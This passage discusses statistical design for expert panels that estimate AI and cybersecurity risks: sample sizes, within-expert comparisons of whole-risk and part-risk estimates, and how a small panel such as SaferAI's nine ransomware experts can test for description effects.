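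A study of AI risks may need the larger number even if the effect is substantial, because experts disagree about these risks so much. Suppose reviewers' estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. The researchers would then compare the logarithms of the estimates, and if a description doubled everyone's estimate, d would be only 0.3. They would need about 175 reviewers per group to detect that effect.

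The experiment would measure the stability of the experts' estimates, not their accuracy. To learn which description gives more accurate estimates, the researchers could add some questions whose answers will be known within months, such as whether a given type of security incident will occur, and score both groups on those.

### What a small panel can do

SaferAI recruited nine cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study. If a panel of that size were split into two groups, it would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. Having each expert judge both versions would work better, because an expert's general caution affects both answers and largely cancels out of the ratio between them.

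Each expert should judge the whole risk first and its parts some weeks later, with other questions in between, to make it harder to match the second set of answers to the first. If the description makes no difference, an expert's parts should total more than the whole about as often as less. At least eight of nine experts would then differ in the same direction only about 4% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence of an effect. But in Hill's study, 25 of 32 search planners gave the parts a higher total. If the same proportion held among the nine, there would be only about a 38% chance that at least eight gave the parts a higher total. The panel should therefore judge several risks, and judge the parts first for some of those risks in case the experts' views shift over the weeks.

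A panel with time for only one risk can still check whether the gap affects its decision. If the estimate for the whole is below the limit and the sum of the parts is above it, the experts should look for routes they had forgotten, check whether the parts overlap, and explain which figure they trust and why. If both are well below the limit, the panel can report both figures and move on.
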